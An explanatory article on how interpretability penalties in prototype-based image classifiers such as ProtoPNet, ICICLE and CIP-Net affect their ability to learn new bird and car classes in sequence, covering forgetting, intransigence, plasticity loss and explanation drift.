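# Interpretability regularisation and a network's ability to learn new concepts

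## What is an interpretability regulariser, and how is its cost to new learning measured?

An interpretability regulariser is a penalty added to a neural network's training to keep its internal features close to concepts or example parts that people can recognise, so that a person can check the network's decisions. For example, if a classifier identifies a bird as a woodpecker by its head and wing, the unit labelled "head" should respond to heads. Keeping features stable while the network learns something new keeps the old explanations valid, but it may leave the network too little flexibility to learn distinctions that nobody planned for. Most research on this trade-off uses image classifiers that learn groups of classes one after another, a setting called continual learning.

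### A bird classifier with fifty new species to learn

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the picture. Its largest component is the backbone, which turns an input into a representation, meaning the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers before the final answer. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the representation is a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe one patch of the picture.

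A layer of prototypes follows the backbone. A prototype is a stored vector that stands for a recognisable image part, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. In ProtoPNet, each prototype is a copy of the numbers for one patch of a real training photograph, so a person can look up what it stands for. The network measures the distance from each prototype to each of the 49 cells, turns the prototype's smallest distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499 and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network added up scores like these and identified the species correctly.

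A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "curved beak", and that some unit or direction in the representation is meant to detect. It is expressed in words rather than shown through an example, as a prototype is. Concept bottleneck models base their final decision only on a layer of named concept scores.

The experiments repeatedly use two photograph collections: CUB-200-2011, with 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models. The classes in each collection share most of their parts and differ in small details, so they suit explanations based on parts. In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) split the 200 bird species into four groups of fifty and trained a prototype network on one group at a time, keeping no photographs from earlier groups.

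Suppose such a network has been trained on fifty species and is then trained on fifty more. At ten prototypes per species, it gains 500 new prototypes. Even if the 500 old ones stay fixed, the old explanations can change, because old and new species share one backbone. Training on the new birds changes the backbone, so it computes different numbers for an old photograph. A prototype that used to match the woodpecker's head may now lie closest to a patch of bark.

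Freezing the backbone would prevent this. But if two of the new sparrows differ only in a stripe above the eye, the frozen backbone may give both heads nearly the same numbers. Every head prototype is then about equally far from both birds, so adding more prototypes does not help. In that case the backbone has to change, and it is unclear how much it can change before the old explanations are no longer valid.

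### The penalty and its weight

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower a number called the loss. For an ordinary classifier the loss measures how wrong the answers are. An interpretability regulariser adds a second quantity to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability penalty

The penalty grows as the features depart from the chosen concepts or prototypes, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. At λ = 0, training is unconstrained. As λ rises, training keeps the features closer to the human-readable ones but allows more classification errors. Many systems use several penalties, each with its own weight. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the same sum for language models and let the weights change during training.

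Some of these penalties make features readable, and others keep readable features from changing. ProtoPNet has two of the first kind. One draws at least one patch of every training photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. Rymarczyk and colleagues use the second kind, which they call interpretability regularisation. It penalises the network for changing how strongly image patches match the prototypes of earlier groups. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for named concepts through distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce outputs of a saved earlier one. The second kind conflicts most directly with new learning, because its whole effect is to resist change.

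Rymarczyk and colleagues varied λ on the four groups of birds. When λ was too small, the network stayed flexible but forgot the earlier species and scored badly, while too large a value made it lose plasticity and could stop it from representing the new species well. They chose λ = 0.01, with a weight of 1.0 on the classification error. Because the regulariser and the classification error have different units, comparing λ values doesn't show which of two systems is more tightly constrained, so researchers compare accuracies instead.

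### Learning in sequence

Stability is the ability to keep what a network learned earlier while it learns something new. Plasticity is the ability to learn the new thing well. Improving one tends to reduce the other, and plain training favours plasticity almost entirely. When Rymarczyk and colleagues fine-tuned their prototype network, meaning they continued training it on each new group of birds, it ended with 75.9% accuracy on the last fifty species but only 0.7%, 1.6% and 3.2% on the first three groups, hardly better than guessing among fifty. A network with a frozen backbone instead scored 80.6% on the first group and between 45.5% and 51.7% on the three later ones.

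A network can collapse as the fine-tuned one did even if it has enough capacity for both the old and new tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that a network may forget its first task when trained on two tasks in turn, yet can often learn both if the training examples are mixed together. The most common remedy, replay, therefore keeps some old training examples and mixes them into later training. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or changes to the network's old outputs, whether or not its features are interpretable. An interpretability penalty may appear to hinder new learning a little or a lot, depending on whether replay already provides some of the same protection.

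Accuracy also depends on what the tester tells the network. In the task-aware setting, the tester says which group an image belongs to, and the network chooses among the fifty species in that group. In the task-agnostic setting, it chooses among all the species so far, 200 by the end. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, argue that the task-agnostic setting is more practical, since someone with a photograph of an unknown bird rarely knows which training session covered it. They add that if each group held a single class, naming the group would give away the answer. The task-aware figure is still useful because it excludes the effect of competition between groups.

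### From a table of accuracies to a cost

Nearly all the usual measures come from one table of accuracies. The entry a(i,j) is the network's accuracy on task j after it has learned task i, measured on test images it never trained on. For a sequence of T tasks, Chaudhry and colleagues define the following measures.

- Final average accuracy is the mean of a(T,1), a(T,2) and so on up to a(T,T).
- Forgetting on task j is the best accuracy that the network ever had on it before the last task, minus a(T,j). The average runs over all tasks except the last.
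- Intransigence on task j is a*(j) − a(j,j), where a*(j) is the accuracy of a reference model on the same task.

The term a(j,j) is the network's accuracy on task j right after training on it. Van de Ven and colleagues call this learning accuracy and suggest comparing it with a baseline to measure plasticity. Intransigence is how far a(j,j) falls below that baseline.

The definition of forgetting uses the best past accuracy because a network sometimes improves on an old task while learning another. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task on which accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Forgetting is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Subtracting from the first accuracy instead would give only 0.2, because it would leave out the improvement from 0.7 to 0.8.

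Final average accuracy alone cannot show whether a penalty has hurt new learning. The invented figures below are for two models that learn the same three tasks.

| | Model A, task 1 | Model A, task 2 | Model A, task 3 | Model B, task 1 | Model B, task 2 | Model B, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | 0.78 | 0.56 | – |
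| After task 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Both bottom rows average 0.60. Model A reached 0.80 on every task when it first learned it, but then lost 0.35 on task 1 and 0.25 on task 2, an average forgetting of 0.30. Model B's average forgetting was only 0.03, but it reached just 0.56 on task 2 and 0.50 on task 3 when it first learned them. If a reference model scores 0.80 on each task, Model A's intransigence is zero, and Model B's is 0.24 on task 2 and 0.30 on task 3.

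A short formula shows how the two failings mix. When a network's best accuracy on each task is the one it had on first learning it, as is the case for both models here,

final average = average accuracy when first learned − ((T − 1)/T) × average forgetting

For Model A this gives 0.80 − (2/3 × 0.30) = 0.60, and for Model B 0.62 − (2/3 × 0.03) = 0.60. If a penalty reduces forgetting just enough to offset the damage it does to new learning, the final average stays the same. If it reduces forgetting by more than that, the average rises, and a paper that reports only averages will show the improvement but not the damage.

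Plasticity gets less attention than forgetting in this literature. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that researchers often treat it as an afterthought and measure it only by training directly on the new task. Two networks may reach the same a(j,j) even though one needs five times as many pictures as the other, and the table of accuracies doesn't show that difference.

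### Three costs that look alike

An interpretable network can score lower than an ordinary one on its newest classes for reasons that have little to do with each other.

The interpretable network may have been less accurate from the start. Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on cropped bird photographs, training on all 200 species at once. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet scored 79.2% and the ordinary network 82.3%. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet's largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and it was ahead on VGG-16 and VGG-19, by 1.5 and 2.9 points. These gaps don't measure the effect of the penalties alone, because ProtoPNet also has a different final layer. A gap of this sort is already present in a(1,1), before the network has to learn a second task. If an interpretable classifier trails by 3 points on its first fifty species and by 10 on its fourth fifty,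 only the extra 7 can count as a cost to later learning.

Javadi and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between interpretable and unrestricted classifiers is wider when classes arrive in sequence than in ordinary training. This suggests that learning in sequence adds to the accuracy lost through interpretability, but it does not show whether the additional loss comes from forgetting old classes, learning new ones poorly or choosing poorly between old and new.

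In the eye-stripe example, the network learns later tasks more slowly or less well because its representation lacks a distinction and the penalty hinders adding it. The clearest sign of this is a task-aware a(j,j) that falls further below a reference as j grows. Old species are not among the options in the task-aware setting, so mistaking a new species for an old one cannot cause a low score. Learning speed needs a separate measurement, such as accuracy after a fixed number of examples or training steps.

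A network can also be biased when choosing between old and new classes, even if its representation is good. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, describe the usual form, task-recency bias. The network learns groups of classes at different times, so their output scores are not on a common scale, and the newest group tends to score highest. The fine-tuned bird network is an extreme case. It scored 75.9% on the last fifty species whether or not it was given the group each image belonged to, but zero on all the older species without that information.

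Rymarczyk and colleagues corrected this bias in their own system by adding a constant to the scores of each earlier group after the last task. They chose each constant so that a set share of the newest group's predictions moved to that earlier group, and they left the backbone and prototypes unchanged. Task-agnostic accuracy on the first fifty species rose from 2.8% to 25.5%, while average task-aware accuracy stayed at 65.4%. This correction can lower accuracy on new species because it moves predictions away from them, and a reader who saw only the task-agnostic figures could mistake that drop for a loss of plasticity.

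Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that froze a sequentially trained backbone and re-aligned only the output layer, which reversed much of the apparent forgetting. Most of the knowledge was still in the representation, but the output layer no longer read it out correctly.

Task-aware accuracy also misses inter-task confusion, which Masana and colleagues distinguish from task-recency bias. A network that never sees a species from the first group alongside one from the third gets no training signal for the features that tell the two apart, and adding a constant to the scores cannot supply those features. This gap in the representation shows up only when all the classes compete. It also helps to explain why Chaudhry and colleagues find intransigence most pronounced in the task-agnostic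 setting without old data, and why storing just a few old examples reduced it considerably. Measuring a penalty's effect on new learning therefore requires both task-aware and task-agnostic accuracy, along with a description of how the system corrects its scores.

### Plasticity also fades without any penalty

Long training alone can make a(j,j) fall, so a fall does not prove that the interpretability penalty is at fault. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary networks can lose the ability to learn in this way. The networks were trained on a long series of two-way choices, such as cats against houses, made by pairing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so any decline had to come from the network. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early pairs, but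 by the 2,000th pair it had fallen to about the level of a linear model, which has no inner layers to build features with.

Their second experiment is closer to the bird case. A network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another image collection, five at a time. It also kept training on the old classes, so forgetting played no part. Accuracy falls anyway as the number of candidate classes grows, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network at every stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The network that learned in sequence was more accurate at first, fell behind after 40 classes and finished 5% lower. Many of its units had by then stopped responding to almost any input.

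Larger models take longer to lose their ability to learn new material. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each per turn. After every full round, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly its errors fell. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters outside the word-embedding table, became worse at learning Vietnamese after the first round, while a model with 83 million became worse only after the seventh. Every size they tried, up to 314 million, eventually declined. They also found signs of the same loss when the languages were mixed together from the beginning.

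How fast a network loses plasticity depends on the test. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that networks keep their plasticity much longer when one task blends into the next. Liu and Mou suspect that benchmarks with abrupt switches exaggerate the problem. The bird and car sequences do switch abruptly, but four groups of birds are a very short sequence compared with 2,000 tasks, so this background loss is probably small there. It is harder to dismiss when researchers split the same 200 species into ten or twenty groups, because in the CIFAR-100 experiment the decline began after eight batches of classes.

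An added penalty can even help a network keep learning. Dohare and colleagues found that with L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights that is unrelated to interpretability, their network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *FIRE* that penalties of this type slow learning if they are too strong and fail to preserve plasticity if they are too weak. Whether an interpretability penalty raises or lowers plasticity in a given network has to be tested by experiment.

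The result depends on the reference model used for a*(j). Chaudhry and colleagues train theirs on the data from all tasks up to j together, and *Incremental learning for audio classification with Hebbian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a jointly trained reference. The shortfall against such a reference includes the effect of the penalty, the effect of learning without the old data, and any loss of plasticity that would occur without the penalty. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) uses a reference that learns the tasks one after another by plain fine-tuning, which comes closer to "the same training without the constraint".

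Plain fine-tuning also has a drawback as a baseline. In the comparison of methods in *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), it scored best on intransigence because it does nothing to preserve earlier learning. Compared with it, almost any protection against forgetting appears to hinder new learning, whether or not the method is interpretable. The fine-tuned bird network of Rymarczyk and colleagues was also still a prototype network, so a comparison with it can show how much their extra penalty hinders new learning, but not how much the whole interpretable design does.

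The fairest reference for an interpretability penalty is a twin that starts from the same network and trains with λ set to zero, on the same tasks in the same order, with the same training budget and the same replay or other protection. Model B's intransigence on task 3 was 0.30 against the jointly trained reference. If its twin reaches only 0.60 on that task, then 0.20 of the shortfall arises without the penalty, and the penalty added the other 0.10.

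## How do prototype penalties decide what may change?

A penalty on change can apply to every number the backbone computes for an image patch, or only to the patch's match score with a stored prototype. The narrower the penalised quantity, the more of the representation stays free for new classes. ICICLE, by Rymarczyk and colleagues, discourages changes in match scores at the patches that most resemble old prototypes. A later system, CIP-Net, discourages changes in the prototypes that old classes use most often. Both build on prototype networks whose own penalties do not protect old classes.

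### How ProtoPNet reaches an answer

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet from the convolutional layers of a standard image network, already trained on ImageNet, and added two small layers that turn the output into numbers between 0 and 1. Every patch becomes a list of 128, 256 or 512 such numbers. If d is the straight-line distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

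Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is high for a close match and approaches zero as the distance grows. Each prototype produces a 7 by 7 map of scores, which can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to show where the match lies. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird's head scored 3.954 against the clay-coloured sparrow head prototype and 1.447 against the Brewer's sparrow head prototype.

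When training begins, a match with one of a species' own ten prototypes has a weight of 1 in that species' total, and a match with another species' prototype has a weight of −0.5. The resemblance to a Brewer's sparrow therefore lowers the clay-coloured sparrow's total by about 0.72.

Training runs through three stages, sometimes more than once. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the final weights stay at 1 and −0.5. Its loss is

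classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

For the cluster cost, the program takes each training photograph, finds the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own species, and averages these distances. The separation cost uses the prototypes of all other species instead and has a minus sign, so the loss falls as those prototypes get further away. One patch close to a prototype of its own species is enough to keep a photograph's cluster cost low. The other 48 patches can take whatever values help the classifier, as long as they don't get close to another species' prototypes.

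In the second stage, called projection, the program replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from the training photographs of its species. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a short way, the correct species' score can fall only by a limited amount. The third stage adjusts only the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero.

All of this assumes that every photograph is available. When the network has to learn a second group of birds and nobody has kept the photographs of the first, the program can compute the cluster and separation costs only from the new photographs. Projection also becomes a problem, because once the backbone has changed, an old prototype no longer exactly matches any patch that the network computes, and the program cannot copy the patch again without the original photograph.

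### Holding the best match still

Rymarczyk and colleagues gave each group of species its own prototype layer and final layer, on top of one shared backbone. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others. They used 0 instead of −0.5 because strong and uneven negative links built up between groups, and the third training stage, which would normally remove them, needs the old photographs. The classification error covers all species so far, while the cluster and separation penalties apply only to the newest group's prototypes.

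The interpretability penalty needs a saved copy of the network from just before the new group. Every new photograph goes through both the saved network and the current one. For one old prototype, the penalty is

sum over all patches of |saved similarity − current similarity| × S

where S, the mask, is 1 for the patches that match the prototype best and 0 for the rest. In the main experiments the mask keeps 1/49 of the grid, which is a single patch.

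Suppose the network is training on a photograph of a new woodpecker, and one of the old prototypes is a red-bellied woodpecker's head. In the saved network, the patch showing the new bird's head matches this prototype best, with a similarity of 3.0. After some training, the current network gives a similarity of 2.6 at the same patch. The penalty for this prototype is therefore 0.4, which adds 0.004 to the loss when λ = 0.01. The other 48 patches can change by any amount without adding to this prototype's penalty.

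The penalty allows old prototypes to move. If a prototype and its matching patch shift by the same amount in the same direction, the distance between them does not change and the penalty is zero. ICICLE therefore preserves the prototype's distance from the patch rather than its position, so the network may rearrange its representation as long as the old matches remain.

The penalty uses only new photographs, so the new birds stand in for the old ones. This works well if they have similar parts. If the first group contained a pelican and no later bird has a similar bill, the pelican-bill prototype still gets a best match in every new photograph, but a poor one, and keeping that match unchanged does little to protect the prototype's response to a real pelican bill. Rymarczyk and colleagues tested ICICLE on birds and cars, where almost every class has the same set of parts, so their results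 can't show how much protection would be lost with more varied classes.

A rough count indicates how much the patches can still change. In ICICLE's bird network, each patch is a list of 256 numbers, so it can move in 256 independent directions. Holding its distance to one fixed prototype removes one of these, since the patch can still move around the prototype on the surface of a sphere. After the first fifty species there are 500 old prototypes, and each picks one patch in every new photograph, giving an average of about ten constraints per patch. Before the fourth group there are 1,500 old prototypes, and the average rises to about thirty. Patches showing a bird's head will have more constraints than patches showing sky. The count also overstates the network's freedom, because one set of backbone weights produces all the patches and cannot move each of them separately. On this estimate,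 the penalty restricts the patches more with each group but still leaves most directions free.

Part of ICICLE's stability comes from its training schedule. For the first few epochs (passes through the photographs) on each group, Rymarczyk and colleagues trained only the prototypes and the two small layers beneath them. After that, they also trained the backbone, but at a tenth of the learning rate used for the prototypes and those two layers.

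### Movement near a prototype costs more

The mask is one source of freedom, and the shape of the similarity formula is another. Rymarczyk and colleagues write the formula with the plain distance instead of its square:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + η))

where η is far smaller than 1. The slope of this curve is the rate at which the similarity changes as a patch moves directly away from the prototype:

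slope = 1/(d + 1) − 1/(d + η)

They give no exact value for η. With η = 0.0001 the formula yields these figures:

| Distance from the prototype | Similarity | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | −9.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | −1.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.18 | −0.03 |

If a patch at distance 0.1 from the prototype moves away by another 0.01, it loses about 0.086 of similarity. A patch at distance 2 that moves away by the same amount loses about 0.0017. The penalty is the size of the change in similarity, so it is over fifty times larger for the patch near the prototype. The choice of η has little effect on this difference, since making η a hundred times larger only reduces the ratio of the two slopes from 54 to 50.

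This also reduces the penalty when a photograph contains nothing like the old prototype. The mask still selects the best-matching patch, but the match is poor, so the network can change that patch's representation with almost no penalty.

In the example of two new sparrows that differ only in a stripe above the eye, both heads may lie very close to an old head prototype. Moving one head away from the prototype then incurs a large penalty, but moving the two heads apart while keeping each at the same distance from the prototype incurs none. Whether the network can find such a movement depends on how many other old prototypes are nearby, since each one restricts movement in another direction.

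The squared distance in ProtoPNet's original formula gives an even sharper contrast. If ε is also 0.0001, the slope is almost a hundred times steeper at 0.1 than at 2. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's distance with a measure based on the angle between patch and prototype, and found that training became much less sensitive to its settings. But the cosine of an angle barely changes near a perfect match and changes faster once the angle is large. A penalty on plain cosine scores would therefore be weakest close to the prototype, where ICICLE's is strongest. Anyone who adopted the angular measure for easier training would have to work out again which features the penalty leaves free.

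ICICLE also works on TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet whose prototypes are built to overlap less with one another. When Rymarczyk and colleagues tested this combination over four groups of birds, ICICLE reached a final average task-aware accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.648 for the best other method they tried on the same network.

### Features, distances or similarities

The same penalty could limit changes in a different quantity. Rymarczyk and colleagues compared three such quantities on the four groups of birds, starting the new prototypes at random values. The figures below are final average accuracies, and the top row shows the same network without a penalty.

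| Quantity held still | Task-aware | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.216 | 0.182 |
| Features of each patch | 0.507 | 0.261 |
| Distances to prototypes | 0.535 | 0.230 |
| Similarities to prototypes | 0.559 | 0.280 |

Holding the features fixed is the strictest choice, because the network must keep computing the same features for patches of a new bird as it did before training on that bird. Holding distances fixed lets a patch's features change as long as they stay equally far from the prototype. Holding similarities fixed allows this too, and also leaves room for the distance to change when a patch is far from the prototype, where similarity changes little with distance. Rymarczyk and colleagues conclude that holding similarities fixed retains the essential knowledge and leaves the most plasticity.

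The task-aware results fit their explanation, since accuracy rises each time the penalty is loosened. The gains are small, though. The strictest penalty already raises the average from 0.216 to 0.507, and loosening it all the way to similarities adds only another 0.052. The task-agnostic results don't follow the same order, because distances score lower than features. Rymarczyk and colleagues give no spread for this comparison, but the complete ICICLE system had a standard error of 0.053 in task-agnostic accuracy over three runs, so the 0.019 lead of similarities over features in that column may well be due to chance.

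These are also final averages, which combine new learning with forgetting. The formula can sensibly be read to mean that similarities leave more plasticity, and the experiment is consistent with this reading but doesn't measure plasticity itself.

Changing the mask size gave a clearer result. Accuracy was highest when the penalty covered only the single best-matching patch, and fell when it covered more. The best penalty weight was well inside the range from 0.0001 to 10 that Rymarczyk and colleagues searched, but the best mask was the smallest the grid allows. An even narrower penalty might therefore do better, for example one that ignores a prototype altogether in photographs where nothing resembles it.

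### Where new prototypes start

ProtoPNet initialises new prototypes at random, which works badly in sequential training. A new bird's wing usually differs only a little from the wings the network has already learned, but a random start may put the new wing prototype far from all of them.

ICICLE looks for starting points for new prototypes near the old ones. It passes the new photographs through the network, scores every patch by its similarity to the closest old prototype, and keeps the higher-scoring half. It then groups these patches into one cluster per new prototype, 500 for a group of fifty species, and starts each prototype at the centre of its cluster.

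With the similarity penalty in place, this raised the final average task-aware accuracy from 0.559 to 0.654 and the task-agnostic accuracy from 0.280 to 0.335. Clustering all the patches gave 0.626 and 0.297. Clustering only patches far from the old prototypes gave 0.592 and 0.290, which Rymarczyk and colleagues attributed to many new prototypes matching background or vague features that appear in any picture.

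The gain of 0.095 over randomly initialised prototypes is nearly twice the 0.052 gained by holding similarities fixed instead of features. Badly placed new prototypes may therefore cause much of the accuracy loss when an interpretable network is trained sequentially, and a designer can recover that part without relaxing the penalty.

The method favours new parts that look like old ones. If a new bird has a bony crest on its bill and no earlier bird had anything similar, the patch with the crest probably falls into the half that ICICLE discards. A prototype can still move to the crest during training, but it starts further away. Bird and car datasets seldom test this.

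### Do the old explanations stay where they were?

To measure explanation drift, Rymarczyk and colleagues compared the image region that a prototype highlights just after the network has learned it with the region that it highlights after later groups. They divided the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together. A score of 1 means that the region hasn't moved, and 0 means that the old and new regions don't touch. They ran several general methods against forgetting on the same type of prototype network:

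| Method | What it holds still | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 0.151 |
| Learning without Forgetting | the saved network's answers | 0.188 |
| Learning without Memorizing | the saved network's attention maps | 0.325 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | weights that mattered for earlier groups | 0.334 |
| ICICLE | match scores at the best patch | 0.728 |

If the two regions are equal in size, a score of 0.728 means they share about 84% of their area, and 0.151 means about 26%. A frozen network would show no drift, but its poor scores on later birds showed that freezing impairs new learning.

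Preserving a network's outputs does little to preserve how it reaches them. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, but its overlap is hardly better than plain fine-tuning's, and for prototypes from the third group it is much worse (0.077 against 0.260). An output is a sum over many prototypes, so different matches in different places can add up to the same total.

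ICICLE has an advantage in this test because its penalty acts on the same match scores that produce the highlighted regions. Rymarczyk and colleagues formally define drift as the average change in similarity over all patches, which is their penalty without the mask. The overlap also measures only location. A prototype could keep highlighting the head while its score comes to depend on the colour of the crown instead of the shape of the beak, and the overlap would stay high.

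### Prototypes that all classes share

CIP-Net, by Di Valerio, Proietti and colleagues (2025), drops separate prototypes for each group. It builds on PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues designed for training on all classes at once.

In PIP-Net, a prototype is one channel of the backbone's output, meaning one position in the list of numbers for each patch. The network converts each patch's channel values into shares that add up to 1, and training pushes one channel's share close to 1. A prototype's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the picture, so it lies between 0 and 1. A species' score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that is never negative. If no familiar part is present, every species scores near zero and the network can return no prediction.

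Nauta and colleagues left out ProtoPNet's cluster cost because it assumes that pictures of one class share the same parts. Their example is a set of drawings of children, who are happy when either the sun or a dog is in the picture. A network that pulls all the happy pictures towards common prototypes may learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog, which no person would recognise as a single thing.

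PIP-Net learns which image patches belong together by comparing two altered copies of the same picture, which may differ in properties such as rotation or brightness. One penalty, the alignment loss, is lowest when the network assigns a patch to the same channel in both copies. The network could minimise this loss by assigning every patch to one channel, so another penalty requires every channel to be active at least once in each batch of pictures.

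With all 200 bird species available together, PIP-Net used 495 prototypes and ProtoPNet used 2,000. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the ten patches that best match a prototype all show the same part of a bird. On test pictures, they did 93% of the time for PIP-Net and 46% for ProtoPNet. Some of that difference comes from PIP-Net's newer ConvNeXt backbone, since PIP-Net scored 65% with a ResNet backbone.

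### Protection for the prototypes that old classes use

CIP-Net keeps the pool of channels and adds a new final layer for each group of species. The old final layers stay frozen while the backbone goes on learning, so the danger to old explanations is that a channel changes its meaning underneath them. A stability term guards against this. For each earlier group it is

average over that group's frequently used prototypes of (largest class weight × distance moved)

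The distance moved is the gap between a channel's current features and those that a saved earlier network computes for it. The class weight is the largest weight that any species in that earlier group gives to the prototype. If one prototype has a largest weight of 2 and another has 0.1, the penalty for the same movement is twenty times as large for the first. CIP-Net sums these averages over all the earlier groups.

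The sum excludes rarely used prototypes. Di Valerio and colleagues rank the prototypes in each group by how often they are strongly present, and treat those below the 75th percentile as rarely used. CIP-Net applies PIP-Net's requirement that prototypes be active only to these, so training uses idle channels for the new birds.

The list of rarely used prototypes combines the lists from all groups, so it includes a prototype that is common in gulls but rare in sparrows. The stability term still holds that prototype in place for gulls, so only a prototype that was rare in every earlier group is free to take on a new meaning.

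ICICLE selects patches, protecting every old prototype where it matches best. CIP-Net selects whole prototypes by how often they are active, before the class weight has any effect, which puts rare but decisive features at risk. Suppose one species out of fifty has a red throat and the network recognises it almost entirely by that. The red-throat prototype is active in about 2% of the group's photographs, so it may well count as rarely used. The stability term would then exclude the prototype despite its large class weight, and later training may make its channel detect something else. In ICICLE, the same species would keep its ten prototypes, each protected by the penalty.

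Di Valerio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. The most frequent prototypes are not always meaningful, and some represent common backgrounds such as sky or sea. Protecting them leaves less capacity for learning new birds. The class weights help to some extent, since a sky prototype that no species relies on has a weight near zero and can change with almost no penalty. But a sea prototype does help identify seabirds, so its class weight may be large. CIP-Net will then preserve the explanation "this is a gull because there is water behind it" as faithfully as one based on the bird's bill. Di Valerio and colleagues also warn that protecting the wrong proportion of prototypes can blur explanations or lower accuracy, especially over long sequences.

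The remaining term discourages the network from classifying new species by combinations of prototypes it already uses for old ones. It multiplies a new species' list of prototype weights by an old species' list entry by entry, adds up the products and squares the sum. If a woodpecker among the old species has a weight of 1 on both "red crown" and "barred wing", a new species with the same two weights gives 2 squared, which is 4. A new species that shares only the red crown gives 1, and one that shares neither gives 0.

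Because the weights are never negative, the products cannot cancel out, and the term reaches zero only when the two species have no prototype in common. It therefore discourages the reuse of combinations and, less strongly, of single prototypes. Such reuse is the main attraction of a shared pool, so how heavily the term is weighted matters a good deal.

Di Valerio and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on four groups of birds. These are the final average accuracies:

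| Version of CIP-Net | Task-aware | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Without the stability term | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Without the term against reuse | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Without the term for fewer prototypes per species | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Without the adjustable scale on the scores | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The stability term prevents most of the forgetting, and removing it lowers performance on the older species. Removing the term that discourages reusing parts leaves the task-aware average unchanged but lowers the task-agnostic one. This makes sense because when the tester names the group, the model doesn't have to choose between an old and a new species, so it does no harm if both depend on the same parts.

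The term that limits how many prototypes each species uses is there only to keep explanations short. Accuracy was 0.03 to 0.04 higher without it, but standard deviations were up to 0.03, and Di Valerio and colleagues treat the two versions as comparable. They could also set the smallest half of the weights to zero without losing accuracy, so the final layers had become sparse largely by themselves.

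The bottom row shows poor learning of new species that could easily be wrongly blamed on the prototype penalties. CIP-Net rescales all its scores to the same range so that newer groups don't outweigh older ones, then scales them up again by a single adjustable number. Without that number, the network retained its first fifty bird species but learned the later ones badly, even though the prototype penalties were unchanged.

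Di Valerio and colleagues measure drift by how much the activation of each class's prototypes changes from group to group, and find that it is mostly stable. They also show two rare cases of drift, one in a background prototype and one in a prototype that drifted despite being protected. They don't use ICICLE's overlap score, so we can't yet tell from these results which of the two systems keeps its explanations more stable.

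### Separate prototypes or a shared pool

Di Valerio and colleagues present lower memory use as a main advantage of the shared pool. ICICLE adds ten prototypes for every new species, or 2,000 for all the birds, while CIP-Net adds none. At 256 numbers each, ICICLE's prototypes take up 512,000 numbers; Di Valerio and colleagues assume 512 each and arrive at about a million. Even the larger figure is only about a twentieth of the roughly 21 million weights in a ResNet-34 backbone. Di Valerio and colleagues also leave out the growth of CIP-Net's final layers, which gain one weight per channel for every new species. Both systems also need a saved copy of the earlier network during training, which takes far more memory than the prototypes do.

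The growth is more noticeable in how much a person has to review. Someone checking all of ICICLE's bird prototypes has to look through 2,000, many of which show nearly the same head or wing. With a shared pool, all species with striped wings can use the same striped-wing prototype.

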